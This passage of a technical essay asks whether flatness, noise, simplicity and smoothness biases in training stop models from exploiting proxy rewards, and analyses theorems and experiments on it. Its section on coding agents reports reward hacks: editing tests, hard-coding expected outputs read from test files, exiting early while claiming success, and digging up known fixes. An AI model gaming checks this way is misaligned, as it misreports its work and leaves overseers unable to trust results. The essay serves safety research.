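Most training uses small random batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the quantity that settles at 2/η is then the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The largest eigenvalue for the full dataset is generally lower, which fits the old observation that small batches and large steps lead to flatter minima. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) demonstrates rising sharpness and the edge of stability in large language models too, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters, during pretraining and the mid-training stage that follows.

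### Noise lowers the trace, if it lasts

The third mechanism can determine which of several equally good fits training reaches. Suppose the two-weight network has reached the perfect fit (10, 0.1) with a step size of 0.01, which is small enough to be stable there. The error is zero, so the weights don't change. If random noise of +0.1 or −0.1 is then added to the target at every step, the squared error averages at least 0.01, and each step shrinks w₁² − w₂² by at least one part in a million on average. The difference halves at least every 700,000 steps or so, and the weights drift toward (1, 1). Throughout this drift, the network's output stays close to the correct function x.

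Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version. Under some smoothness conditions, training with noise of variance σ² in the labels, batches of size B and a small step size η approaches a stationary point of

L + (ησ²/4B) Tr(H).

Here training penalizes the trace of the Hessian. Larger steps add a penalty that falls mostly on the largest eigenvalues. The drift is slow. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) analyzes about 1/η² steps, which is 10,000 for a step size η of 0.01, not counting the constants that made the example above slower.

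The kind of noise matters. Batch noise exists because different examples pull the weights in different directions. At a perfect fit, every example has a gradient of zero, so this noise disappears. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary small-batch training then stays stuck, even at a solution that generalizes badly. In the experiments of *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), adding label noise lowered both the trace and the test loss, while training with batch noise alone ended with a much larger test loss. *Shape Matters* (2020) suggests that adding equal random noise to all the weights does not create a strong enough preference, whereas label noise does.

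*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that, with label noise, Adam penalizes the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of the trace. In the two-weight network, this sum is |w₁| + |w₂|. Both penalties favor (1, 1) there, but in larger networks they can favor different solutions.

### The same mechanisms with a reward

In reinforcement learning the loss is −J, so the steepness, curvature and noise are all properties of the proxy return as a function of the weights. None of them depends on the true reward, so these mechanisms can disfavor an exploit only if it happens to lie in a steep, sharp or noisy region of weight space.

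For the model that chooses between an exploit token and a harmless one, the finite-step effect multiplies the speed of learning by 1 − (η/2)J″. The curvature J″ is positive while the exploit token's probability is below one half and negative once it is above, so the effect first slows learning of the exploit, then speeds it up. At z = 5 with a step size of 1, the speedup is about 0.3%. The ceiling on curvature has no effect in this example, because there is no peak to overshoot and every step along the exact gradient makes the exploit more likely.

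The ceiling does rule out some narrow optima when actions are continuous. For a deterministic robot policy with a = cθ and a reward peak of width w, the curvature in θ is c²/w². Gradient ascent can settle on the peak only if this is below 2/η, which means that

w > c√(η/2).

With c = 1 and η = 0.001, the narrowest stable peak has a width of about 0.022. Training could settle on honest behavior with a width of 1 but not on an exploit with a width of 0.01. The optimistic argument holds in this case, which is its strongest. It fails if c is 0.1, because peaks as narrow as 0.0022 are then stable. Action noise also weakens the argument by blurring the peak. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the curvature at the top of the exploit's peak falls from 10,000 to about 10, so training can settle there, although the policy earns only a tenth of the peak's reward until the noise shrinks.

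When the average reward is the baseline, the noise in a policy gradient comes from differences between the rewards of sampled replies, so a prompt whose replies all earn the same reward adds no noise. A model that reliably uses an exploit is therefore in the same position as a classifier that fits all its training examples. Sampling noise from the exploited prompts no longer pushes the model toward flatter weights, let alone out of the exploit. Noise from other prompts can still move the shared weights, but it has no particular tendency to undo the exploit.

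If a judge makes random errors that have variance s² and are independent of the reply, they add noise to the gradient with covariance s²F. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π times its own transpose, which measures how fast the policy's probabilities change with the weights. For the two tokens, F is p(1 − p), the same as the slope of the return, so unlike label noise, even this noise mostly disappears once the model is confident.

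### Curvature in reinforcement learning experiments

In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) looked for the edge of stability in agents that learn to play simplified Atari games. The agents used DQN and C51, two algorithms that estimate the value of each action, rather than a policy gradient. With DQN, the sharpness clearly reached the ceiling when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but leveled off below it when the agent learned from its own play. C51, which has a cross-entropy loss, showed no consistent pattern, and its sharpness was far above the ceiling in some runs. The paper measured the sharpness of the error in the value estimates, so the results don't show how sharply the return depends on the weights.

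Newer work covers policy gradients more directly. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed PPO with policies that add Gaussian noise to their actions. For one sampled action, the Hessian of PPO's objective has the form

W[(1/σ²) Mᵀ(ξξᵀ − I)M + (1/σ)(…)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and M is the policy Jacobian. The vector ξ is the deviation of the action from its mean in units of σ, and W is proportional to the estimated advantage. As σ shrinks, the first term dominates, so the typical sharpness grows as 1/σ². Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes it about 25 times larger. With a fixed step size, it eventually passes 2/η and training can become unstable. Grieco and colleagues offer this as one reason why PPO agents gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks.

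This instability is not specific to narrow exploits, even though they require precise actions. The factor 1/σ² depends on how precisely the policy acts, whether or not the optimum requires that precision, so a policy that has become precise on a broad, harmless optimum has the same problem. The bound also applies to the average sharpness of individual samples. If the current policy generated the samples, ξξᵀ averages to the identity matrix, so much of this curvature cancels in the expected return unless the advantage depends on ξ. If every action has an advantage of zero, W is zero and the curvature disappears. Grieco and colleagues suggest making the learning rate proportional to σ², which would raise the ceiling as fast as the sharpness grows.

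For language models, the evidence is more indirect. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The reinforcement learning updates tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to each layer's main computations, while supervised fine-tuning targeted them. The paper interprets this as avoiding directions of high curvature, but it uses those weights as a proxy for curvature because measuring it directly in a large reasoning model takes too much computation. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) does compute Hessian eigenvalues for models trained on human preferences, but only for the output layer, and it cautions that these eigenvalues do not establish robustness for the full model.

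Training may also favor some behaviors directly. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) cites a theoretical argument, known as RL's Razor, that training on a model's own samples favors solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model. If the argument is right, reinforcement learning works against behavior that was rare before training, even without an explicit KL penalty. This would do little to prevent ordinary flattery, which the original model already produces.

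### How much reward a simpler solution is worth

None of this shows how strong the preference is when an exploit earns more reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) answer this exactly for an idealized learner in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace gradient training with a form of Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it as data arrive.

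The regret G(θ) is the highest achievable return minus J(θ). After n trajectories, the learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nGₙ(θ)), where Gₙ is the regret estimated from those trajectories. Weights with high regret become exponentially less probable, but a region containing many nearly equally good solutions gets their combined probability, so its volume matters as well as its regret.

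The *local learning coefficient* (LLC), written λ, measures how quickly this volume shrinks. The volume of weights around a solution whose regret is within ε of the solution's regret shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets small. For a bowl with positive curvature in d directions, each direction contributes a width proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. A direction in which the regret rises with the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4 to λ, and a direction in which it doesn't rise at all adds nothing. A lower λ therefore means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer aspects of the weights have to be exactly right.

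The LLC does not measure sharpness. The two-parameter bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1 and the one with curvatures of 60 and 60 both have λ = 1. In the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the rescaling that makes ordinary sharpness measures unreliable leaves the LLC unchanged.

After n trajectories, the weights that matter around a solution are those whose regret is within about 1/n of its own, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The total probability near the solution is then roughly exp(−nG) · n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the *free energy*:

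F ≈ nG + λ log n.

The learner favors the solution with the lowest free energy. Suppose one solution is simpler, while another has a regret that is lower by δG and an LLC that is higher by δλ. The free energy of the simpler solution exceeds that of the other by

nδG − δλ log n,

which is zero when

n/log n = δλ/δG.

Below this value of n, the learner prefers the simpler solution. Above it, the learner prefers the one that earns more. With δλ = 10, which is the difference that 20 additional curved directions would make, the switch happens at these points:

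| Gap in average return, δG | Trajectories before the switch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 650 |
| 0.01 | about 9,100 |
| 0.001 | about 117,000 |

A training run with 1,000 updates and 500 replies per update produces n = 500,000 trajectories. By then, an exploit that is more complex than honest behavior by δλ = 10 is favored over honest behavior if it raises the average proxy reward by more than about 0.0003. The threshold is this low because the reward advantage grows in proportion to n, while the complexity penalty grows only with log n.

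Sharpness matters even less, because it changes the free energy only by a constant. If two peaks have the same λ but one is 10,000 times as sharp in a single parameter, the volume around the sharper peak is 100 times smaller, which adds log 100, or about 4.6, to its free energy. If the reward at the sharper peak is 0.1 higher per trajectory, about 46 trajectories make up for this.

Regret here is measured on the proxy reward, so an exploit with the highest proxy return has no regret. It may also be simpler than honest behavior. A model that gives the same empty answer to every prompt probably places fewer constraints on its weights than a model that solves the problems. If so, both terms favor the exploit from the start. Elliott and colleagues make a similar point about reward models, which may learn to prefer longer answers because this is simpler than recognizing quality.

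The theorem's main condition is that no possible trajectory earns more than the optimal average return from its starting point. This holds when actions have deterministic results and the network can represent an optimal policy. The theorem may not apply to environments where a policy can beat that average by luck.

### Opposing staircases in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 open squares. The mouse earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese, discounted by a factor γ for each additional move. In a fraction 1 − α of the episodes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. In the rest, it is on a random square. A network with 15 convolutional layers chose the moves. The researchers trained it with Adam and REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, without a baseline. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements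 of mouse and cheese, so they could compute the regret exactly.

The policy improved in three phases. In the first, the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. In the second, it took a shortest route to the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. The regret stayed roughly level for a long time in each phase and fell sharply between phases. To estimate the LLC, the researchers sampled many settings of the weights close to the trained ones and measured how much the regret rose on average. The table gives the results for 25 networks trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

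| Phase | Behavior | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC rose whenever the regret fell, and both changed in steps over training. With the researchers' settings, an LLC estimate of 329 means that sampling nearby weights raised the average regret by about 0.33, compared with 0.03 in the first phase. So the policies that earned more reward were also more sensitive to changes in their weights, and training moved to them anyway.

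The second phase also shows how simplicity can work against the designer. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have kept running to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Other settings produced different sequences, and with α = 0.7 and γ = 0.99 the networks skipped the second phase.

In every run, the LLC estimate gradually fell during the third phase, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training finding simpler representations of the same policy. It resembles the two-weight network's drift from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1), which changed the weights but not the function. Similar drift could occur after a network learns an exploit, and it would simplify the exploit's weights without making the exploit less common.

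The formula's exact numbers may not apply to gradient training. Elliott and colleagues derived only qualitative predictions from it, and they describe the relation between the Bayesian learner and gradient training as an open problem. A rough calculation from their results suggests that the two can differ a lot. In the 40% of episodes where the cheese is always in the corner, the first-phase mouse wastes about four moves against the walls. With γ = 0.98, this lowers its average return over all episodes by about 0.03 compared with the second phase. The difference in the LLC is 98, so the Bayesian learner should switch after about 34,000 trajectories, or sooner if the other episodes widen the gap in return. Each update used at least 9,600 trajectories, so the switch should come within the first four updates. In the researchers' fit to their training runs, the transition came after about 990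 updates.

Part of the mismatch may come from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would double δG and move the Bayesian switch earlier, but it would hardly affect training with Adam, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients. The other likely reason is that gradient training has to move from one solution to the next in small steps, using its own samples, while the Bayesian learner compares all the solutions at once. A network can therefore stay with a simple policy much longer than the formula predicts, as the mouse did, whether that policy is honest or an exploit.

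## Smooth policies and exploits that change from input to input

A policy is *smooth* in its input if its output changes slowly as the input changes. For example, the mouse's first policy ignored the cheese and moved up or left from wherever it stood. Smoothness is easy to confuse with flat weights and broad optima because "smooth" and "simple" can describe all three. For a robot that observes s and chooses an action a = π_θ(s), smoothness concerns changes to s, flatness concerns changes to θ, and breadth concerns changes to a.

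If flat weights make a policy smooth, so that it acts similarly in similar situations, then a preference for flat weights would protect against exploits that need different actions in similar situations. The link between flat weights and smoothness has some mathematical support, but smoothness wouldn't prevent exploits that don't need such differences.

### From the first layer to the input

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a network multiplies its input x by a matrix of first-layer weights W₁ before doing anything else. The output f therefore depends on x only through the product W₁x. Write g for the gradient of the output with respect to that product. Then

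∇_{W₁} f = g xᵀ and ∇ₓ f = W₁ᵀ g.

The first gradient has size ‖g‖‖x‖. The second has size at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Combining them gives

‖∇ₓ f‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) ‖∇_{W₁} f‖.

If a network's output hardly responds to small changes in the first-layer weights W₁, it can't respond much to small changes in the input x either. A small change to x affects the rest of the network only by changing W₁x, and a small change to W₁ could have changed W₁x in the same way.

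To connect this with flatness, Ma and Ying assume that the network has a single output and fits all n training examples perfectly. With half the squared error as the loss, the trace of the Hessian is then the average of ‖∇_W f(xᵢ)‖² over the examples, so

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) Tr(H).

For example, if ‖W₁‖ is 2, every input has length 10 and the trace is 100, the root-mean-square slope of the output at the training inputs is at most 2.

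The bound is useful only if the inputs aren't close to zero and the first-layer weights aren't large. For example, the two-weight network w₂w₁x computes the function x, with a slope of 1, at both (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). For the single input 1, the bound on the squared slope is 2 at the first point but about 10,001 at the second. The second point also shows that the converse fails, because a sharp network can compute a very smooth function.

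Ma and Ying reply that training rarely produces such lopsided weights, since gradient descent roughly preserves the balance between neighboring layers. In a network they trained to classify pictures of clothing, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and then stayed almost constant. Across many trained networks, those whose outputs were less sensitive to the weights were also less sensitive to the inputs. Larger steps and smaller batches reduced both sensitivities.

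The step size alone gives a much weaker guarantee. The ceiling of 2/η applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and with P weights the trace can be up to P times as large as that eigenvalue. With a million weights, a step size of 0.1 and the same ‖W₁‖ and inputs as before, the bound allows a root-mean-square slope of almost 900. Ma and Ying use higher moments of the gradient to derive further bounds that depend less on the number of weights. They also extend the results from the training inputs to small regions around them, but not to inputs far from the training data.

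The same reasoning applies to a policy trained on reward. Take a deterministic policy that sits at the top of a Gaussian reward peak of width w in every situation. Each situation contributes ‖∇_θ a‖²/w² to the trace T of the return's curvature (ignoring its sign), so

E‖∇ₛ a‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖s‖²) · w²T.

If the peak moves as the situation changes, the policy needs a nonzero slope to follow it, and the inequality sets a minimum for T. Halving the peak's width or doubling its speed quadruples that minimum. If the peak doesn't move, the left side is zero and the inequality doesn't require any sharpness. The peak may still be sharp in the weights, but that has nothing to do with input smoothness.

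### How far the guarantee reaches

For networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, a stronger result describes the whole function and doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved that if gradient descent with step size η can settle on a perfect fit f, then

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

The basic version assumes that no kink in the function falls exactly on a training point. The function consists of straight pieces, so the integral adds up the changes in slope where the pieces meet, each multiplied by a weight g(x). Larger steps allow less total bending. In one demonstration, tripling the step size when training was close to a solution made the loss jump, and training ended at a different, smoother function.

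The weight g(x) is largest in the middle of the training data and falls toward the edges. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is about 0.14 at the center and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, a single kink can change the slope by at most 68 at the center, but by up to about 55,000 at x = 0.9. Outside the range of the data, g is zero, so there is no limit on how much the slope can change.

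*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extended this approach to networks with several inputs. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), Liang, Qiao and colleagues dropped the requirement of a perfect fit and calculated how much protection remains with many inputs. For data spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the weight on a unit that switches on at distance t from the center falls roughly as (1 − t)^(d+2). In 10 dimensions, a unit that switches on halfway to the edge gets about 1/4,000 of the weight of one that switches on at the center.

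A flat network can therefore contain units with large weights, as long as each is active on very few inputs. Liang and colleagues call this *neural shattering* and observed it in a network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with 10 inputs. With large steps, training reached a flat solution in which each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.1. With small steps and weight decay, every unit stayed active and the error was 0.06.

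They also proved that flat solutions generalize, but very slowly in high dimensions. In the worst case, the gap between training error and true error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) for n examples and d input dimensions. Halving this limit takes about 45 times as many examples in 10 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 100. For solutions with small weights, the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors, so about 16 times as many examples are enough to halve it.

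These theorems cover networks with one hidden layer that learn by regression, so they don't apply directly to a language model trained on reward. But they weaken the idea that flatness forces a policy to behave similarly in similar situations. A flat network can respond very differently in a small region of its input space, and high-dimensional spaces have an enormous number of these regions. A flat policy could therefore still use an exploit on a few unusual inputs that fall in such a region.

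### Adversarial examples

Trained networks are not smooth in every direction, because adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs, can change their outputs drastically. These are best known from image classifiers, but they also affect policies. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with ordinary policy gradients, then slightly altered what the robots observed. They compared random changes with changes chosen to do damage, and also trained robots against an adversary.

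| Robot | Ordinary training, no change | Random change | Worst attack | Trained against attacks, no change | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Random changes to the observations lowered the return by at most 12%, while the worst attacks destroyed it. So these policies are smooth in most directions but not all. Training against attacks made the policies more robust but greatly reduced their return without attacks.

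Flattening the loss around the weights closes part of this gap for image classifiers. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM raised accuracy under attack from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Their explanation, which resembles Ma and Ying's, is that changing a layer's weights and changing its input have similar effects on the product of the two. Training directly on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 52–58%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 58–64%.

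Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, explain why flatness is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. For one example, the measure of relative flatness that they use is the product of three things: the squared size of the last layer's weights, the squared size of the features it receives, and

Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. With two classes, this last factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% confident, whether or not it is correct. When the researchers followed an attack step by step, the sharpness rose until the image reached the boundary between two classes. It then dropped almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. A confidently learned exploit is on a plateau for the same reason.

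Walter and colleagues also derived a formula for how far an input can move before the loss rises by a given amount. Opazo showed that this guarantee is wrong. The formula leaves out the gradients for individual examples, which can be nonzero at a minimum even though their average over the training set is zero. In Opazo's counterexample, the training set contains the same input three times, twice with one label and once with the other. The model's best prediction gives the more common label a probability of 2/3. Moving the input by 1% then raises the loss on an example with that label by more than 210 times what the formula allows. In tests on five trained image classifiers, small changes to the last layer's features always raised the loss by more than the formula's main term. Opazo repaired the bound by adding the missing gradient. The observation that attacked images end up in flat, confident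 regions doesn't depend on the formula.

Adversarial examples show that a trained function can change quickly, but not that training could use those quick changes to collect reward. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that gives some evidence that it could. They altered images so that a classifier would mistake, for example, birds for bicycles, then trained a new model on the altered images with the mistaken labels. The new model did well on ordinary images. So the patterns that fooled the first classifier, which people couldn't see, also helped tell real birds from real bicycles, and networks had learned them because they lowered the loss. A network might likewise learn an exploit that depends on fine details of its input, if those details predict reward.

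The same essay argues that better training may remove much of this roughness. Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers to resist small changes to images, then looked for slightly larger changes that would still fool them. Those changes also altered what people saw in the images. A commenter objected that such training needs a list of allowed changes and correct labels for the results. It is unclear what either would be for an AI system that can act on the world in any way.

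### Low frequencies first

Networks also tend to learn slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones. This *spectral bias* doesn't depend on flatness. It appears even when training steps are so short that the ceiling on curvature never matters.

The simplest account assumes that the network's output changes almost linearly with its weights. The error can then be written as a sum of waves, and each step of gradient descent on squared error multiplies the wave of frequency k by 1 − ηλ_k, where η is the learning rate. For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and inputs spread evenly around a circle, λ_k falls roughly as 1/k², so a wave of frequency 50 takes about 2,500 times as many steps to learn as a wave of frequency 1. This happens because all inputs share the same weights. Updates from neighboring inputs add up when the output has to move in the same direction for most of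 them, as in a slow wave, and mostly cancel when it has to move in opposite directions, as in a fast one.

Spectral bias makes a network learn the fast wave more slowly, but the network can still learn it eventually. The bias therefore protects against an exploit only if training ends before the policy learns the exploit, or if the policy settles on something else first.

### An exploit that moves

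A smoothness bias makes it hard for a policy to follow an exploit whose location changes quickly with the input, but not one that stays in one place, however narrow it is. In the simplest example, the situation s is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the policy picks a number a. The proxy reward is 1 if a is within 0.05 of sin(ks), and 0 otherwise. The frequency k controls how quickly the exploit moves as s changes.

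At k = 50, similar situations need very different actions. A policy that is too smooth to follow the wave and stays at a = 0 earns the reward only where the wave happens to pass within 0.05 of zero. This is a fraction

(2/π) arcsin(0.05) ≈ 3.2%

of all situations. At k = 0, the exploit is always at zero and the same policy earns the reward every time. The half-width is 0.05 in both cases. Changing it gives the following results for a policy that stays at zero:

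| Half-width of the exploit | Reward at k = 0 | Reward at high k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 0.32% |

A constant policy is as smooth as possible, and it can sit on an arbitrarily narrow peak as long as the peak doesn't move.

The exploit's width determines how accurate the policy has to be. A policy might follow the wave with the right timing but too little amplitude, so that a = c·sin(ks). With a half-width of 0.05, it earns the reward in 6% of situations at c = 0.5, in 33% at c = 0.9 and in all of them at c = 0.95. If the exploit were narrower, c would have to be closer to 1 to earn the reward as often. At k = 0, the policy needs the same accuracy but only has to get one number right, and every situation helps to train that number.

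The results on stable minima give a rough idea of which frequencies training can't learn. Suppose a network with one hidden layer learns the exploit by regression, from many examples of the correct action. Mulayoff and colleagues' bound implies that training can't settle on a wave with k above about 14 at a step size of 0.1, or above about 46 at a step size of 0.01. Neither limit depends on the width of the exploit, because regression doesn't use the reward.

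Smoothness could protect honest behavior. If the honest action is always 3 and earns 0.5, a policy that can't follow the fast wave does better by staying honest, because even the best constant action aimed at the exploit, a = 0.95, earns the reward in only 14% of situations. But at k = 0 the exploit earns 1 everywhere and is no harder to represent than the honest action. Smoothness favors the exploit if the honest action changes from input to input and the exploit doesn't. This is common in practice, since correct answers usually depend on the question.

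### Reward hacks in coding

Coding agents illustrate this contrast. Developers often train them by rewarding them when their programs pass a set of tests, but passing the tests only roughly measures whether a program is correct. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists several known ways to cheat: changing or deleting the tests, writing programs that treat the tested inputs as special cases, and making the program stop early while reporting success.

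Stopping early is close to the k = 0 case. If the test runner accepts a report of success, the same trick works for every task, while an honest solution has to be different for each one. A bias toward smooth policies therefore favors this exploit over honest work. The exploit may still be narrow, because a small error can make it fail, but the model needs to learn it only once.

Special-casing looks like the high-frequency case. The program hardcodes the expected answer for each tested input, and answers that pass one task's tests are useless for another's. If the agent can't see the tests, it has to work out these answers from the task, which may be as hard as solving it.

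But an agent that can read the tests doesn't have to learn the answers. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes episodes in which an agent opened the file of test cases, found the expected outputs and wrote a program that returned them. The program is different every time, but the procedure is the same. In the sine example, this would be like giving the policy sin(ks) as an extra input. The policy could then set a equal to that input, which is a very smooth function however large k is. How quickly an exploit varies therefore depends on what the policy can observe, as well as on the reward.

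*EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that makes it easy to hard-code answers or edit test files. The coding agents OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both explicitly hacked the reward on it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every leading model it tested exploited flawed task specifications, in coding and other domains. It also reports that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially raised the rate of exploitation.

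Gui's own experiment shows how one procedure can carry over to many tasks. Models were given 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel, with every copy of the real solutions removed. Nearly every model still went looking for them. The models usually began by working honestly. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history for a later fix, then its low-level storage, and then the rest of the computer. Different models used similar sequences of commands. Gui interprets this as a shortcut they learned in training environments where the answer was available. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it was run on finished models and didn't examine their training.

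Looking up an existing fix can also raise scores substantially. When Cursor, a company that makes coding software, switched to stricter test conditions that put known fixes out of reach, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting fell from 91% to 82%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Cursor also had a second model review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on a different benchmark. The reviewer judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts.

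Models can also invent a new exploit for each task by reasoning about it. Rogero quotes notes that OpenAI models wrote to themselves during training. In one, a model noticed that some tests checked only the program's return value, and planned to report success for an empty input without running the real computation. That trick was specific to one set of tests, but looking for what the tests don't check is a general strategy. A smoothness bias on the trained policy would do little to stop this strategy, because the exploits vary with the model's reasoning about each task.

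Features that all tasks share can also affect how often a model cheats. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution. An instruction not to cheat lowered this rate to 20%, and lowered the rate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 45% to 37.5%. It would be harder to explain why one general instruction reduced cheating on so many tasks if the models had learned a separate exploit for each one.

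Outside coding, an exploit can be as simple as mentioning a particular kind of creature. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the chatbot learned to mention them. A reply on almost any subject can mention goblins, so the chatbot could learn this exploit without tracking the details of the prompt.

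None of these reports measured how smooth the models were, or how often training missed an exploit because it changed too quickly from input to input. Exploits that never developed also don't appear in such reports, so the prevalence of general tricks is only weak evidence that smoothness shaped which exploits the models learned. It is better evidence that smoothness is not enough to prevent reward hacking, since many known exploits work in much the same way across tasks.

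## Experiments that flatten the weights or compare flatness

A few experiments bear more directly on the optimistic argument. In these, researchers flattened the weights during training and then checked whether the model exploited its reward less. Ackermann and colleagues did the most thorough one. They trained language models with a penalty on the size of the gradient and also tried to prove that such a penalty should help.

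### From flat weights to an accurate proxy

Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalizing the size of the gradient leads training to flat maxima in parameter space.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar actions with very different proxy rewards.
3. Such pairs are mistakes by the proxy, so a policy that rarely produces them stays where the proxy is more accurate.

The first step relies on earlier work on gradient penalties, including Barrett and Dherin's. The second assumes a Gaussian policy with fixed noise Z, and a proxy reward that is smooth in the action, meaning that its slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. Suppose the mean action can shift by up to D in any direction while the average proxy reward falls by no more than L̂. Then the slope of the proxy at the mean action is at most

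G = L̂/D + βD/2 + βE‖Z‖.

The slope can grow by at most β per unit of distance from the mean, so it can't exceed a steeper value K/δ within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/β of the mean. If two actions lie within δ of each other and their rewards differ by more than K, at least one of them must be farther than r from the mean. The probability of drawing such a pair is therefore at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r).

This step has the same flaw as Lee and Yoon's theorem, which gives an upper bound on D, but a guarantee requires a lower bound. The proof also assumes that the policy Jacobian has full row rank, so for a single prompt one could repair the proof with the Jacobian's smallest singular value. But that assumption makes flatness unnecessary. If the weights can move the mean action in every direction, the average proxy reward has zero slope at any interior maximum, sharp or flat, and G shrinks to βE‖Z‖.

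The bound therefore depends on the proxy being smooth, and narrow exploits are far from smooth. For a reward peak of height 1 and width 0.01, and noise of standard deviation 0.1, β is 10,000 and βE‖Z‖ is about 800. The steepest slope on the peak is about 61. The bound covers only slopes above 800, so it gives no information about this exploit.

The third step assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If two actions within δ of each other differ by more than K on the proxy, and K is greater than Lδ, the proxy must be exaggerating the difference. Ackermann and colleagues measure the error with the *Bradley-Terry loss*, the standard loss for training reward models on human comparisons. It converts a difference in reward into a probability of preferring one reply, using the logistic function σ, and penalizes wrong predictions. They prove that the proxy's loss exceeds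 the true reward's loss by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P,

where P is the probability of drawing such a pair. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013.

This proves that sharp pairs imply an inaccurate proxy, but the argument depends on the converse, that a policy without sharp pairs has an accurate proxy. A proxy that rises smoothly with the length of a reply has no sharp pairs and can still be badly wrong. Also, the Bradley-Terry loss compares only replies that the current policy writes. If every reply contains a trick that adds 5 to its score, the differences between scores stay the same, so the loss can be as low as it is for the true reward even though the replies are useless.

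Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they warn that their proof does not rule out flat but wrong maxima. They say they know of no proxy with such maxima. Zhao and colleagues described a judge that kept rewarding many kinds of near-empty answers, and it looks like a candidate.

The proof also doesn't cover language models, whose actions are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between replies by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations. Even then, the true reward for a math problem may jump from 1 to 0 between two answers that are nearly the same, which would break the assumption behind the third step.

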